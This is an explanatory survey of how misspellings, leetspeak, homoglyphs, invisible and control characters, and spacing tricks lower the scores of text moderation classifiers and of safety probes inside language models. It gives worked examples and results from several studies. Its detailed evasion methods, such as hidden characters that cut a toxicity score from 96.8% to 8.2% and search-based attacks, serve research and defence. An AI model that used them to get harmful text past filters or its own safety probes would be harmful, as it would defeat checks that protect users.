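# Robustness of text moderation classifiers to misspellings and obfuscated harmful wording

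## What text moderation classifiers do and how spelling varies

A text moderation classifier is a program that gives text a harm score or a harm label. Social networks, comment sections, online games and chatbots use the result to block a message, hide it or queue it for a human moderator. A classifier is robust to misspelling to the extent that its result stays the same when a message's spelling changes but its meaning does not. A person can easily read "you are an idoit", but the classifier may give it a much lower harm score than the correctly spelled version. Hosseini and colleagues showed in 2017 that typos could lower the scores of Perspective, Google's classifier of toxic comments. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) extended the experiment to seven hate speech classifiers from the research literature.

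### Scores, thresholds and errors

OpenAI's moderation service is a typical case. A developer sends it a text, and it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, such as harassment, hate and violence, with a yes-or-no flag for each category and another for the text as a whole. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide for developers, defines the score as the model's confidence that the text belongs in the category. Perspective's number has a slightly different meaning. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, defines toxicity in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion, and the score estimates how many readers would see the comment that way. A passage of its documentation that a user quoted on GitHub gives the example "You are an idiot": a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people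 would find it toxic. Neither number measures how bad a message is. (Perspective has long been the standard instrument of research on toxicity, but not for much longer: according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on 31 December 2026.)

An operator picks a threshold, say 0.7, and removes every text that scores above it. A misspelling can therefore get a message past the filter with a small drop in score if the message was already near the threshold. A message at 0.74 needs to lose only 0.05, while the filter would still catch a message at 0.97 that lost 0.2. Some services use grades instead of a number. Microsoft grades the severity of harmful text, and its default filter for language models removes anything at medium severity or above.

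Suppose that 100 messages arrive, 20 of them harmful, and that the classifier sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful messages | 15 | 5 (false negatives) |
| 80 harmless messages | 10 (false positives) | 70 |

Recall, the share of harmful messages that the classifier catches, is 15/20, or 0.75. Precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, is 15/25, or 0.60. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or 0.67. If the writers of five of the caught messages misspell the word that signals harm, and all five scores fall below the threshold, then recall, precision, and F1 all fall to 0.50. Accuracy, the share of all 100 messages classified correctly, drops only from 85% to 80% because most of the messages are harmless, so it is a poor measure of the effect of misspelling.

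Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and the effect can be large. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier with a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. On one set of English prompts, the largest version scores an F1 of 68.9 (out of 100) in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, but on another set it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold. One way to avoid choosing a threshold is to average over all of them. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) does this by reporting the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. It reports these figures by category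 of harm, not by quality of spelling.

The operator decides what happens to a flagged message. Conversation AI, the project behind Perspective, advised against automated moderation because the models made too many errors, and suggested using them to help human moderators choose what to review. OpenAI likewise describes its scores as signals for the developer's policy, not automatic blocking decisions. Human review is better at correcting wrongly flagged harmless messages than at catching misspelled harmful ones. A moderator can read "idoit", but will see the message only if its score was high enough to put it in the queue.

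### The families of classifier

The simplest moderation classifier flags any text that contains an exact match for a word on a list. Moderation systems still use such lists alongside newer methods. For example, Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* lets customers use blocklists of their own terms in addition to its severity thresholds.

A word-based model learns from labelled examples how strongly each word, or short run of words, points towards harm. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026), on a classifier for gaming chat, shows that word-level statistics remain in use. To find the telltale vocabulary of a class of messages, it picks out each word *w* for which

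(n(w,c) / N_c) / (n(w) / N) ≥ 5,

where n(w,c) counts the word within class c, n(w) counts it in the whole collection, and N_c and N are the sizes of the two. If "idiot" occurs 50 times in 1,000 toxic messages and 60 times in all 10,000, the ratio is 0.05/0.006, about 8, and the word qualifies. A misspelling that nobody in the collection used has no count at all.

Character n-gram models apply the same kind of learning to runs of consecutive characters. With runs of three, "stupid" becomes *stu*, *tup*, *upi* and *pid*, and a typo usually leaves some of these unchanged. Two of the seven models that Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt work this way, using runs of one to five characters from Wikipedia comments.

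*NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) tested BERT and RoBERTa alongside Perspective. BERT and RoBERTa are transformers, neural networks that interpret each token using the tokens around it. They split text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of words and word pieces. A common word usually stays whole, while a rare or misspelled one breaks into fragments.

Byte and character transformers don't use a fixed vocabulary. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes one built for Perspective that reads text as bytes, the numbers a computer uses to store characters. At each position, the model scores blocks of one to four bytes and blends them according to their scores, so it learns its own units during training. The developers chose a size of about 102 million parameters for the standard version to keep responses fast.

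Guard models are language models with extra training to label text as safe or unsafe, often used to check what goes into or comes out of a chatbot. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) puts the moderation policy in the model's input as a numbered list of categories, followed by the conversation. The model first answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that word serves as the score. It then names any categories violated. This model has seven billion parameters, while the guard model in *GLiGuard* (2026) has 300 million, according to *Opir* (2026).

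An operator can also skip the special training and prompt a general language model to label the text. Several general Qwen models labeled each text in Qwen3Guard's training data this way, and their labels, combined by vote, reached an F1 above 0.9 against human labels.

### Forms of spelling change

Researchers call a change to the written form of a text a perturbation if a reader can still recover the meaning. The main types differ in how they change the characters.

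| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Lost letter | stupid → stupd |
| Added letter | stupid → stuepid |
| Swapped letters | idiot → idoit |
| Repeated letter | stupid → stuuupid |
| Digit or symbol for a letter | idiot → 1diot |
| Space or punctuation inside a word | idiot → id iot |
| Homoglyph | "idiot" with a Cyrillic *o*: the same to the eye, a different code to the computer |
| Invisible character | "idiot" with a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen |
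| Sound-alike | stupid → stoopid |
| Change of script | Hindi बेवकूफ ("fool") → bewakoof |

Leetspeak replaces letters with digits or symbols that resemble them. Studies list different kinds of spelling changes, and their lists only partly overlap. Ye and colleagues sort the spellings people write online into five types, two of which involve mixed capitals. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the filter on the streaming site Twitch, adds words written backwards and combinations of several changes in one word. Other writing systems allow further changes. Korean builds each syllable from parts, and *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) covers swapping one part for another that sounds similar and rotating letters by 90 or 180 degrees. Polish writers can drop the marks from letters such as *ą* and *ś*, which is one of the changes tested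 in *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier.

"Homoglyph" is the most loosely used of these terms. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), on detecting AI-written text, uses it for Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes and for full-width and stylised Latin letters. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026), on automated fact-checking, includes the substitution of *ñ* for *n*, although the difference is easy to see. Two studies of "homoglyphs" may therefore have tested their classifiers on quite different texts.

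### Accident, expression and obfuscation

A typo is an accident. Expressive spelling is deliberate but not meant to hide anything, as when someone writes "stuuupid" so that the reader hears the word drawn out. Obfuscation is a deliberate change meant to hide the wording from a filter.

The form of a misspelling does not show which of these it is. *DECEIVE-AFC* swaps adjacent letters to simulate common typing errors, links sound-alike spellings to non-native speakers in particular, and describes leetspeak as both a habit of online communities and a means of attack. Invisible characters also have innocent uses. Thai and Khmer put no visible spaces between words, and the zero-width space marks where a line may break. *Institutional Books* (2026) reports that software for turning scanned pages into text also inserts it at random. Repeated letters can be correct too. *CANDLE* (2026), on the clean-up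 of Arabic text, gives an example in which collapsing a legitimate double letter produces "The Hashemite Queen of Jordan", presumably from "The Hashemite Kingdom of Jordan".

A classifier that receives only the text cannot tell from the spelling whether "stpid" is a typo or an attempt to get past a filter, because the characters are the same. Any evidence of intent lies outside the spelling, for example in the account's history, where the correctly spelled version may appear a minute earlier. A filter that treated odd spelling as a sign of guilt would produce false positives among people still learning the language. Intent also hardly matters to the target, since "you are stpid" is an insult either way. A robustness test can measure whether the classifier catches the text, but not whether the misspelling was deliberate.

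Paraphrase and coded words are a separate problem from misspelling. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish changes to characters, words and sentences, and only changes to characters concern spelling. A paraphrase of "you are an idiot" might be "you are a fool" or "there is nothing between your ears". A coded word is an ordinary word to which a group has given a second meaning, as when the members of a forum agree to write "genius" for "idiot". Correcting the spelling doesn't help with either, because the spelling is already standard. The distinction is less clear when a typo produces another real word. Ye and colleagues review machine-made errors that include a neighbouring-key typo turning "like" into "lime". A reader can then work out the intended word only from the rest of the sentence.

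### The readability condition

Every test of robustness to misspelling depends on one condition: a person must still be able to read the altered text. Chai and colleagues quote a standard definition of a successful attack that makes the condition explicit. With *F* for the classifier, *x* for the original text, *x′* for the altered one and *y* for the correct label, it requires

F(x) = y, F(x′) ≠ y, and x ∼ x′,

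where ∼ means that people cannot perceive a difference. That is right for a perfect homoglyph and too strict for a typo, since anyone can see that "idoit" is not "idiot". Chai and colleagues themselves work with a weaker requirement, that both texts convey the same meaning. Without some such requirement a missed message proves nothing: if nobody can make out the insult, the classifier that lets it through has made no error. The first part of the definition matters as well. When a classifier already misses the correctly spelled text, its failure on the misspelled one tells us nothing about spelling. A paired test, which scores the same text in both forms, separates the two cases.

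Researchers keep altered text readable in different ways. The typo generator from Gröndahl and colleagues makes one swap per word and leaves the first and last letters alone, because psychologists had found that changes in the middle of a word disturb reading least. The Korean study excludes deletions from its sound-based changes on the ground that they remove too much information. Ye and colleagues had five paid workers judge each altered sentence. Of the 1,707 sentences that remained after an attention check, 1,339 (78.4%) passed as good. Workers rejected more than 30% of the sentences with dropped letters or special characters. This check was lenient, though, because the workers saw the correct sentence next to the altered one, and recognising a word is easier than deciphering it without help.

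Researchers must also choose how much effort a reader may need to understand an altered text. Gröndahl and colleagues accept texts with every space removed. They concede that this markedly harms legibility, but argue that a sender who wants to get a message across may accept that readers have to work to understand it. Under this standard, part of any fall in recall may come from texts that many readers would also give up on.

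## Why a changed spelling can change the decision

A moderation classifier works on numbers that stand for words, word pieces, characters or bytes, and its score depends on what it learned about those numbers in training. Typing "idiiot" for "idiot" changes some or all of the numbers, even though a reader barely notices. How much this affects the score depends on the kind of classifier.

### Words and the unknown token

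The simplest word-based model, logistic regression, gives each word in its vocabulary a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁ + w₂ + …

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights of the words, and b is a constant, usually negative because most messages are harmless. In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) trained a model of this kind on about 1.8 million comments and used the 50,000 words with the highest weights as their list of toxic vocabulary.

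Suppose b is −3, "you" has a weight of 0.4, "are" and "an" have 0, and "idiot" has 4. For "you are an idiot", z is 1.4 and the score is 0.80. If someone writes "you are an idiiot" instead, the model has no entry for "idiiot", so it substitutes the unknown token, a single placeholder for every word outside the vocabulary. If the placeholder has a weight of 0, z falls to −2.6 and the score to 0.07.

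The message "yuo are an idiot" also contains one typo, but it loses only the 0.4 for "you" and still scores 0.73. With a threshold of 0.7, the filter catches this message and misses the other one. Most of the words in an insult contribute little to its score, so a typo in one of them has little effect. For this reason, Kurita and colleagues altered only words from their list of toxic vocabulary in their test.

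A model can also learn a weight for the unknown token itself. Gröndahl and colleagues tested five of their rebuilt models on tweets that were offensive but not hateful. One model correctly let 89% of them through, while the other four let through between 23% and 40%. The higher figure came from that model's small vocabulary rather than from an ability to tell rudeness from hate. The model replaced over 40% of the words in an average tweet with the unknown token, which it had learned to associate with harmless text. In a model like that, misspelling an insult removes the insult's own weight and adds one that favours a harmless label.

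Some clean-up before classification helps, but only with the spellings it was written for. Kurita and colleagues reduced any letter repeated more than three times in a row to a single letter, which turns "stupiiiiddddd" into "stupid" but leaves "iidiot" unchanged.

### Character n-grams

A character model has no whole word to lose. Let # mark the start and end of a word. Then "idiot" contains five trigrams, or runs of three characters: #id, idi, dio, iot and ot#. "Idiiot" contains six: #id, idi, dii, iio, iot and ot#. The two spellings share four trigrams out of seven distinct ones, an overlap of 4/7, or 0.57. The same calculation for other spellings gives:

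| Spelling | Trigrams shared with "idiot" | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| idiiot | 4 of 7 | 0.57 |
| id.iot | 3 of 8 | 0.38 |
| "idiot" with a Cyrillic *o* | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| idoit | 1 of 9 | 0.11 |

A reader would rank these changes differently. The Cyrillic *o* is impossible to see but changes more trigrams than the extra *i*, which anyone can spot, and "idoit" is easy to read but keeps only one trigram. Replacing one letter in the middle of a word changes all three trigrams that contain it, and swapping two neighbouring letters changes four. Short words lose the largest share of their trigrams because they have so few. Real character models usually combine runs of several lengths, and the shortest runs survive more often, though a single letter is weak evidence of an insult.

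If the weight of 4 from the earlier example is split equally among the five trigrams of "idiot", and unfamiliar trigrams get no weight, each of the five gets 0.8. "Idiiot" keeps four of them, so z is 0.6 and the score is 0.65, far better than the word-based model's 0.07. With a threshold of 0.7, the message is still not flagged, because its original score of 0.80 was not far above the threshold.

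### Word pieces

Most large language models break rare words into pieces with a method called byte-pair encoding. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) give the example of Meta's language model Llama 2, whose tokenizer splits "directing" into "direct" and "ing". These pieces are useful because "direct" carries the meaning and "ing" carries the grammar.

A typo tends to make the tokenizer split a word into less useful pieces. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token. With one extra letter it becomes "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg". Neither piece relates to age, and "you" is a common word with its own meaning. "Idiiot" would probably be split too, into pieces that depend on the tokenizer's vocabulary.

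A model also can't easily learn a general rule about typos from such pieces. Kurita and colleagues make this point about fastText, which represents a word through the character sequences inside it. Swapping two letters is the same operation for the person typing, but it changes those sequences in a completely different way from one word to the next.

### Code points, bytes and invisible characters

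Unicode, the standard computers use for text, gives every character a number called its code point. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022), a paper on image generators, lists the Latin *o* (U+006F), the Cyrillic *o* (U+043E) and the Greek *o* (U+03BF), which look the same on screen. A word-based model with only the Latin spelling in its vocabulary treats "idiot" with a Cyrillic *o* as an unknown word. Other systems can make stranger errors. In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues typed "paypal" with a Cyrillic *a* into Google Translate, which returned the Russian word for "father".

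UTF-8, the most common way to store Unicode text, uses one to four bytes for each code point. In hexadecimal, "idiot" is 69 64 69 6F 74. With the Cyrillic *o* it becomes 69 64 69 D0 BE 74, so four of the original five bytes remain. Models that take bytes as input never need an unknown token, so they are a possible remedy, but they must still have learned that D0 BE in the middle of a Latin word stands for an *o*.

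A zero-width space adds three bytes, E2 80 8B, but is invisible to the reader. Writers can add as many invisible characters as they like, and the title of *Bad Characters* contains 1,000. Boucher and colleagues also describe changes made with two kinds of control characters. The first kind sets the direction of text so that people can mix Hebrew or Arabic with left-to-right scripts, and it can make a stored "4321" appear as "1234". The second is the backspace, which hides the letter before it from the reader, although the classifier still receives that letter. In one of their examples, a toxicity classifier gave "You are a coward and a fool" a score of 96.8%. After five hidden letters were added, the sentence looked the same but scored 8.2%.

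Boucher and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly modifies the most successful attempts, to find the most damaging positions for their changes. A stray invisible character would usually do less harm. The researchers used this method to test open-source models and commercial services for translation, toxicity detection and other tasks. Every system was vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of change (invisible characters, homoglyphs, reordering and hidden deletions), and most were vulnerable to all four. The tests date from 2021, and a service can remove many of these characters before it classifies a text, although some have legitimate uses.

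### Why a list of variants is not enough

Misspellings such as "idiiot" are hard to cover with a blocklist because there are so many of them. A word of *n* Latin letters allows *n* deletions, *n* − 1 swaps of neighbouring letters, 25*n* substitutions and 26(*n* + 1) insertions, for a total of 53*n* + 25 single edits. (Norvig's essay *How to Write a Spelling Corrector* gives 54*n* + 25, because it counts the replacement of a letter by itself.) For "idiot" the total is 290. Five of these are duplicates, since inserting a second *d* before or after the first gives the same result, and likewise for the other letters. That leaves 285 different spellings.

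A second edit roughly squares the number of possibilities. There are about 92,000 ways to make two successive edits to "idiot", and although many produce the same spelling, tens of thousands of different spellings remain. A list that left these out would miss some ordinary typos, because typos often involve more than one edit. The developer of the spell checker After the Deadline found that the correct word was within two edits of the misspelling 96% of the time and three edits away in another 1.5% of cases.

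These figures assume the 26 lower-case letters. Unicode had 143,859 characters when Boucher and colleagues wrote, and a writer can insert any of them at six positions in "idiot", for a total of more than 860,000 possible single insertions. Most would look odd, but people can ignore many odd characters when they read.

A computer could store a long list, but a more serious problem is that some entries would be innocent words. "Idiom" is one substitution away from "idiot", so a filter that blocked every word one edit away from "idiot" would also block people asking about an English idiom.

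### What the training data contain

Whether a variant spelling changes the classifier's decision depends more on how often it appeared in training than on how odd it looks. If "stoopid" appears in thousands of training comments, a word-based model learns a separate weight for it. A word-piece tokenizer may give it its own token, or at least split it the same way each time, so that the model learns what the pieces mean together. The classifier then treats "stoopid" like any other word that often appears in insults. A typo that looks much more ordinary to a reader may have appeared rarely or never in training.

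A guard model built on a large language model learns first from a vast general collection of text, then from a much smaller set of examples with moderation labels. It may have learned a variant spelling from the general text even if that spelling never appears in the labelled examples. This gives it an advantage over a classifier trained only on a few hundred thousand labelled comments.

Labelled comments may also contain few deliberate obfuscations. Kurita and colleagues note that the commenters in their datasets faced no toxicity filter and so had no reason to disguise their wording. A classifier trained on such comments learns mostly from undisguised insults. Once an operator uses it to block messages, some writers will change their spelling, and the messages will look less and less like the training data.

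A model that has not seen a variant has to rely on the remaining letters and the context. Kurita and colleagues give the example of "duck", which usually means the bird, but which people also write to disguise a swear word. Only the surrounding words show which is meant. In "nobody likes you, you idiiot", the first three words already suggest hostility, but a one-word reply has no surrounding words for the model to use.

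### How language models rebuild broken words

Large language models often cope well with misspellings, and researchers have started to work out how. A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. Kaplan and colleagues took words that Llama 2 normally handles as single tokens and split them artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". If the model reassembles the word, the hidden state of "ts" should come to resemble the numbers that represent "cats". This happened for more than 80% of the words at the best layer, about halfway through the model.

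When the words contained typos instead of clean splits, the model's recovery rate fell to about 40%. About a third of the misspelled words did not match the original at any layer. Wrong letters therefore make a word much harder for the model to recover than broken tokens alone.

The network rebuilds a split word in two steps. First, attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, combines information from the word's earlier pieces into its last piece. Then the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each token separately, supply the representation of the whole word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found a similar two-stage process in the early layers of twelve models from eight families. Its method requires words that have a single token of their own, so it is unclear whether the process is the same for rare words, which tokenizers always split.

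Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* that models depend on the rebuilt words and need them in the early layers. They fed questions to three models one character at a time, with every letter correct. On four question-answering tests, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B lost between 2 and 9 percentage points of accuracy, while the smaller Llama 3.2 3B lost between 31 and 36. The researchers then removed the component of the hidden states that corresponded to each rebuilt word. Accuracy fell sharply when they did this from the early layers onwards, but hardly changed when they started in later layers. Blocking attention between the letters of a word in the early layers also reduced accuracy.

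However, recovering more words does not guarantee better answers. At its best layer, Llama recovered 56% to 71% of the words, depending on the test, and Qwen recovered 51% to 55%, yet Llama lost far more accuracy. This may be partly because Llama recovered only about a quarter of the words in its early layers.

In a study of real typos and the use of context, Tsuji and colleagues gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word, "cygnet". They kept only the definitions that the model had answered correctly, then inserted one random letter or digit into the most important word. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, 93% for the 9-billion model and 95% for the 27-billion model, so a single added character caused some errors even in the largest model.

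The researchers also identified the 0.5% of neurons that responded most specifically to typos. Switching them off in the smallest model reduced its accuracy from 86% to 73% on misspelled definitions and from 100% to 84% on correctly spelled ones. The neurons that help with typos also help with normal text, so the model does not seem to contain a separate spelling corrector.

### How a typo disturbs a classifier inside a language model

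None of those experiments involved moderation. The closest is *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), which tests probes, small classifiers that take a language model's hidden states as input. The probes separate harmless requests to a chatbot from malicious ones, including scams, unsafe requests, and attempts to override the chatbot's instructions or safety training. The results help explain the mechanism, but the probes don't detect insults, so the percentages do not carry over to abusive comments.

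The researchers first looked at single typos in which someone hits a neighbouring key. They treated each hidden state as a direction and measured how far the typo rotated it. At the misspelled token, the average rotation was between 43° and 56° in three models. For comparison, the final hidden states of two different prompts in Llama 3.1 8B were 34.6° apart on average. The chosen typos left the number of tokens unchanged, so the rotation cannot be explained by words being split into more tokens. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of the disturbance remained.

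They then trained a simple probe on the hidden state at the end of the user's message, using examples from 29 public datasets. They tested it by adding several common errors to each prompt, including typos, a misplaced capital and changed punctuation. These errors averaged 3.3 character edits per prompt, mostly near the end. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. With the threshold set to flag 5%, it fell only from 99.5% to 96.7%. The researchers reset the threshold for the misspelled prompts, so the 12-point loss was not just a general drop in scores that an operator could correct the same way.

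The scores of most malicious prompts hardly changed (the median change was close to zero and the mean was −0.05), but one prompt in twenty lost 0.49 or more, enough to take a confident detection below many thresholds. A small average change in score can therefore coincide with a 12-point drop in recall.

The language model usually still understood the misspelled prompt. When the researchers asked Llama for the capital of "Crance", it replied that they probably meant France, and that the capital was Paris. Yet the hidden state that the probe used had rotated by 44°. In 94.6% of 594 response pairs, a second language model judged that the misspelling had not changed the first model's understanding of the request. A language model can therefore understand a message even when a classifier attached to it fails.

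The effect of a misspelling depends largely on which tokens' hidden states the classifier uses. Probes that combined the hidden states of the whole message lost no more than 0.5 points of recall to the same set of errors. With a typo in every second word, two types of these probes lost about 4 points, and one that averaged all tokens equally lost 17. Adding about 30 tokens of neutral text after the message and applying the original type of probe at the end of that text reduced the loss from 12 points to 0.6. A probe trained on misspelled examples lost 3.7. The benefit of the added text fits the finding that the disturbance fades with distance. A guard model whose prompt continues after the user's message might benefit similarly, but David and colleagues did not test one.

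Even without typos, their probe's accuracy fell from over 99% to 77.5% on datasets left out of its training. The 12-point figure comes from prompts similar to those the probe was trained on, so the effect in a live service could be quite different.

### False positives on harmless text

The same mechanisms can also raise the score of a harmless message. Suppose a student asks "what does this idio mean?", having dropped the last letter of "idiom". "Idio" contains the trigrams #id, idi, dio and io#. It shares three of six distinct trigrams with "idiom" and three of six with "idiot", an overlap of 0.50 in both cases, so on this measure the typo is as close to the insult as to the intended word. A character model that has learned a strong weight for "idiot" will add much of that weight to the student's score.

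The unknown token can cause similar errors in word-based models. The model that Gröndahl and colleagues examined had learned to associate this token with harmless text, but a model could learn the opposite if, for instance, most of the misspelled comments in its training data were abusive. With the constant of −3 from the earlier example and a weight of 1.5 for the unknown token, a friendly message with three typos would score 0.82. Surnames, foreign words and technical terms outside the vocabulary would raise the score in the same way.

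Language models can make a different mistake by recovering the wrong word. A model that has learned to interpret "duck" as a disguised swear word may do so even when the message is about an actual duck, especially if the message is short.

David and colleagues found that the bundle of errors raised the probe's score on harmless prompts by 0.02 on average, and by 0.185 or more for one in twenty. Malicious prompts fell below the threshold more easily than harmless ones rose above it. But most services handle far more harmless messages than malicious ones, so a small increase in the share of harmless messages flagged can still affect many people. If a service handles a million harmless messages a day, flagging an extra 0.5% of them means 5,000 more errors a day.

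Research on misspelling has often concentrated on harmful texts that classifiers miss. Kurita and colleagues did so because people who post harmless comments have no motive to get them misclassified. That is a good reason in studies of deliberate obfuscation, but it doesn't apply to typos, which people make by accident.

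## Experiments with computer-generated misspellings

Researchers measure the effect of misspellings most directly by taking texts that people have labelled as harmful, changing the spelling with a program, and comparing the classifier's results on the two versions. As long as people can still read the altered text, its meaning and correct label stay the same, so any fall in recall must come from the spelling.

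How far a classifier's performance falls depends on how the program chooses its changes. "You are an idiot" has 13 letters. A program that changes one at random will change "idiot" five times in 13, and otherwise a word that adds little to the harm score. A fixed rule, such as swapping two letters in every long word, changes "idiot" every time. A search tries changes on a classifier and keeps those that lower the score, so it soon finds "idiot" and the change that lowers the score most. A classifier that looks robust to random changes can therefore look fragile under a search.

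Most of these experiments alter only harmful texts, so they can't measure any rise in false positives.

### Random noise

Abusaqer and Saquer (2026), in *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA*, added random noise to 3,000 hateful tweets and ran two classifiers on them. One was a standard RoBERTa model trained on tweets of the same kind, and the other was their own extension of it. The program deleted, replaced or inserted characters at three rates. On the unaltered tweets, the standard model had an F1 of 97.49 (out of 100). On the altered ones it scored:

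| Type of noise | 5% of characters | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 92.56 | 85.45 | 76.17 |
| Replacement | 92.25 | 86.25 | 79.02 |
| Insertion | 93.37 | 87.93 | 81.20 |

Deleting 15% of the characters lowered the score by 21.32 points. The loss grew faster than the deletion rate. The first 5% of deletions accounted for 4.9 points, the next 5% for 7.1 and the last 5% for 9.3.

Noise at a low rate per character damages a large share of words. If the program deletes each character with the same probability, a five-letter word survives intact with a probability of 0.95⁵, or 0.77, at the 5% rate, 0.59 at 10%, and 0.44 at 15%. Deleting 10% of characters therefore damages about four in ten five-letter words, which helps to explain why the model lost 12.0 points in that test but only 3.3 when 10% of whole words were deleted.

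The researchers also replaced words with slang, which made no difference. The F1 was exactly the same whether the nominal rate was 10%, 20% or 30%, so the program may have found hardly any words it could replace. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the model copes with slang.

These figures measure how well the classifiers sorted hateful tweets by target (age, ethnicity, gender, religion or other). Every tweet in the dataset is hateful, so an error means that a model chose the wrong category, not that it missed hate speech. Sorting by target depends on words that name a group, while moderation also depends on words that express hostility, so noise may affect the two tasks differently.

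The standard model's starting accuracy is also oddly high. In cross-validation, which tests a model only on tweets left out of its training, it was 95.02% accurate, but it reached 97.50% on the 3,000 unaltered tweets. Chance would rarely shift the accuracy by as much as one point in a random sample of that size. Some of these 3,000 tweets may have been in the training data. If so, the fall in accuracy could be larger or smaller on new tweets.

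The extended model held up slightly better, falling 18.89 points at 15% deletion. Abusaqer and Saquer attribute this to the knowledge about hate speech that they built into it as a graph of the five categories. But as they describe it, the graph is the same for every tweet, so it can't contain information about a particular misspelled word. The extended model also has extra layers, which may explain the difference.

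They report no check of whether people could read the altered tweets. At 15% deletion, "you are too old and stupid to understand this" loses about seven characters and might become "yu are to ld and stpid to undrsand ths". Most readers could probably understand that. But random deletions sometimes fall close together and make the most important word unreadable, and the workers who judged altered sentences for Ye and colleagues rejected many of those with dropped letters. Some of the loss at the highest rate may therefore come from tweets that people would also struggle to read.

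### Fixed rules

The 2018 experiment by Gröndahl and colleagues is the best-known test of this kind, though it is now mainly of historical interest. They rebuilt five kinds of classifier from four earlier papers and trained one of them on three different datasets, which gave seven combinations of model and data. Then they altered the hateful texts in each test set in four ways:

- swapping two letters inside each word of four letters or more
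- replacing certain letters with digits, a simple form of leetspeak
- splitting each content word with a space
- removing all the spaces

The table gives F1 scores on hateful texts, on a scale from 0 to 1. CNN+GRU and LSTM are neural networks that take whole words as input. Tweet set A has about 24,800 tweets, of which 1,430 are hateful. Set B has about 15,800, of which about 5,000 are racist or sexist. Set C has about 2,400, of which 414 are hateful, mostly towards refugees and Muslims.

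| Model and data | Original | Typos | Leetspeak | Spaces added | Spaces removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character logistic regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Character neural network, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| CNN+GRU, tweet set A | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| CNN+GRU, tweet set B | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| CNN+GRU, tweet set C | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
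| LSTM, tweet set B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Word logistic regression, tweet set A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

F1 understates how many texts the models missed. If the harmless texts stay as they are, the number of false positives does not change, and

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f),

where r is recall and f is the number of false positives divided by the number of hateful texts. Gröndahl and colleagues don't give recall separately. Suppose, for the CNN+GRU model on tweet set B, that recall and precision both started at 0.76. Then f is 0.24. For F1 to fall to 0.27, recall must fall to about 0.19, and for F1 to fall to 0.09, recall must fall to about 0.06. On these assumptions, the model caught three hateful tweets in four with normal spelling, one in five with typos and one in 17 with leetspeak. For the character logistic regression, the same calculation gives a fall from 0.75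 to 0.54 with typos.

The zeros in the last column arise because a message without spaces looks like one long word that is not in the vocabulary. A word-based model treats it as a single unknown token and so gives every message the same score. In these models that score was on the harmless side of the threshold. If it had been on the other side, the models would have caught every hateful message but also flagged every harmless one. The character models did better because most runs of characters survive the removal of spaces, but they lost the runs that mark where words begin and end.

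Leetspeak reduced the performance of all the word-based models more than typos did. One likely reason is that the typo rule doesn't change words of three letters or fewer, while the leetspeak rule can change words of any length.

Robustness depended on the training data as well as the type of model. When the program split words with spaces, the CNN+GRU model kept more than half of its F1 on tweet set B but almost none on set C, perhaps because a small dataset gives a model a small vocabulary. Gröndahl and colleagues write that CNN+GRU resisted every change better than LSTM, another word-based network, when both were trained on set B, but their results show the opposite for typos and leetspeak.

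The character models resisted changed characters but were vulnerable to added words. When the researchers left the spelling unchanged and added between 10 and 50 harmless words to the end of each text, the models' F1 fell to between 0.47 and 0.50, lower than with any of the misspellings.

The rules distort text much more than ordinary typing errors do, because they alter most of the words in a message. Gröndahl and colleagues did not test whether people could read the results, and relied instead on psychology papers. One of these, a 2006 study by Rayner and colleagues, found that jumbling the letters in words slows reading.

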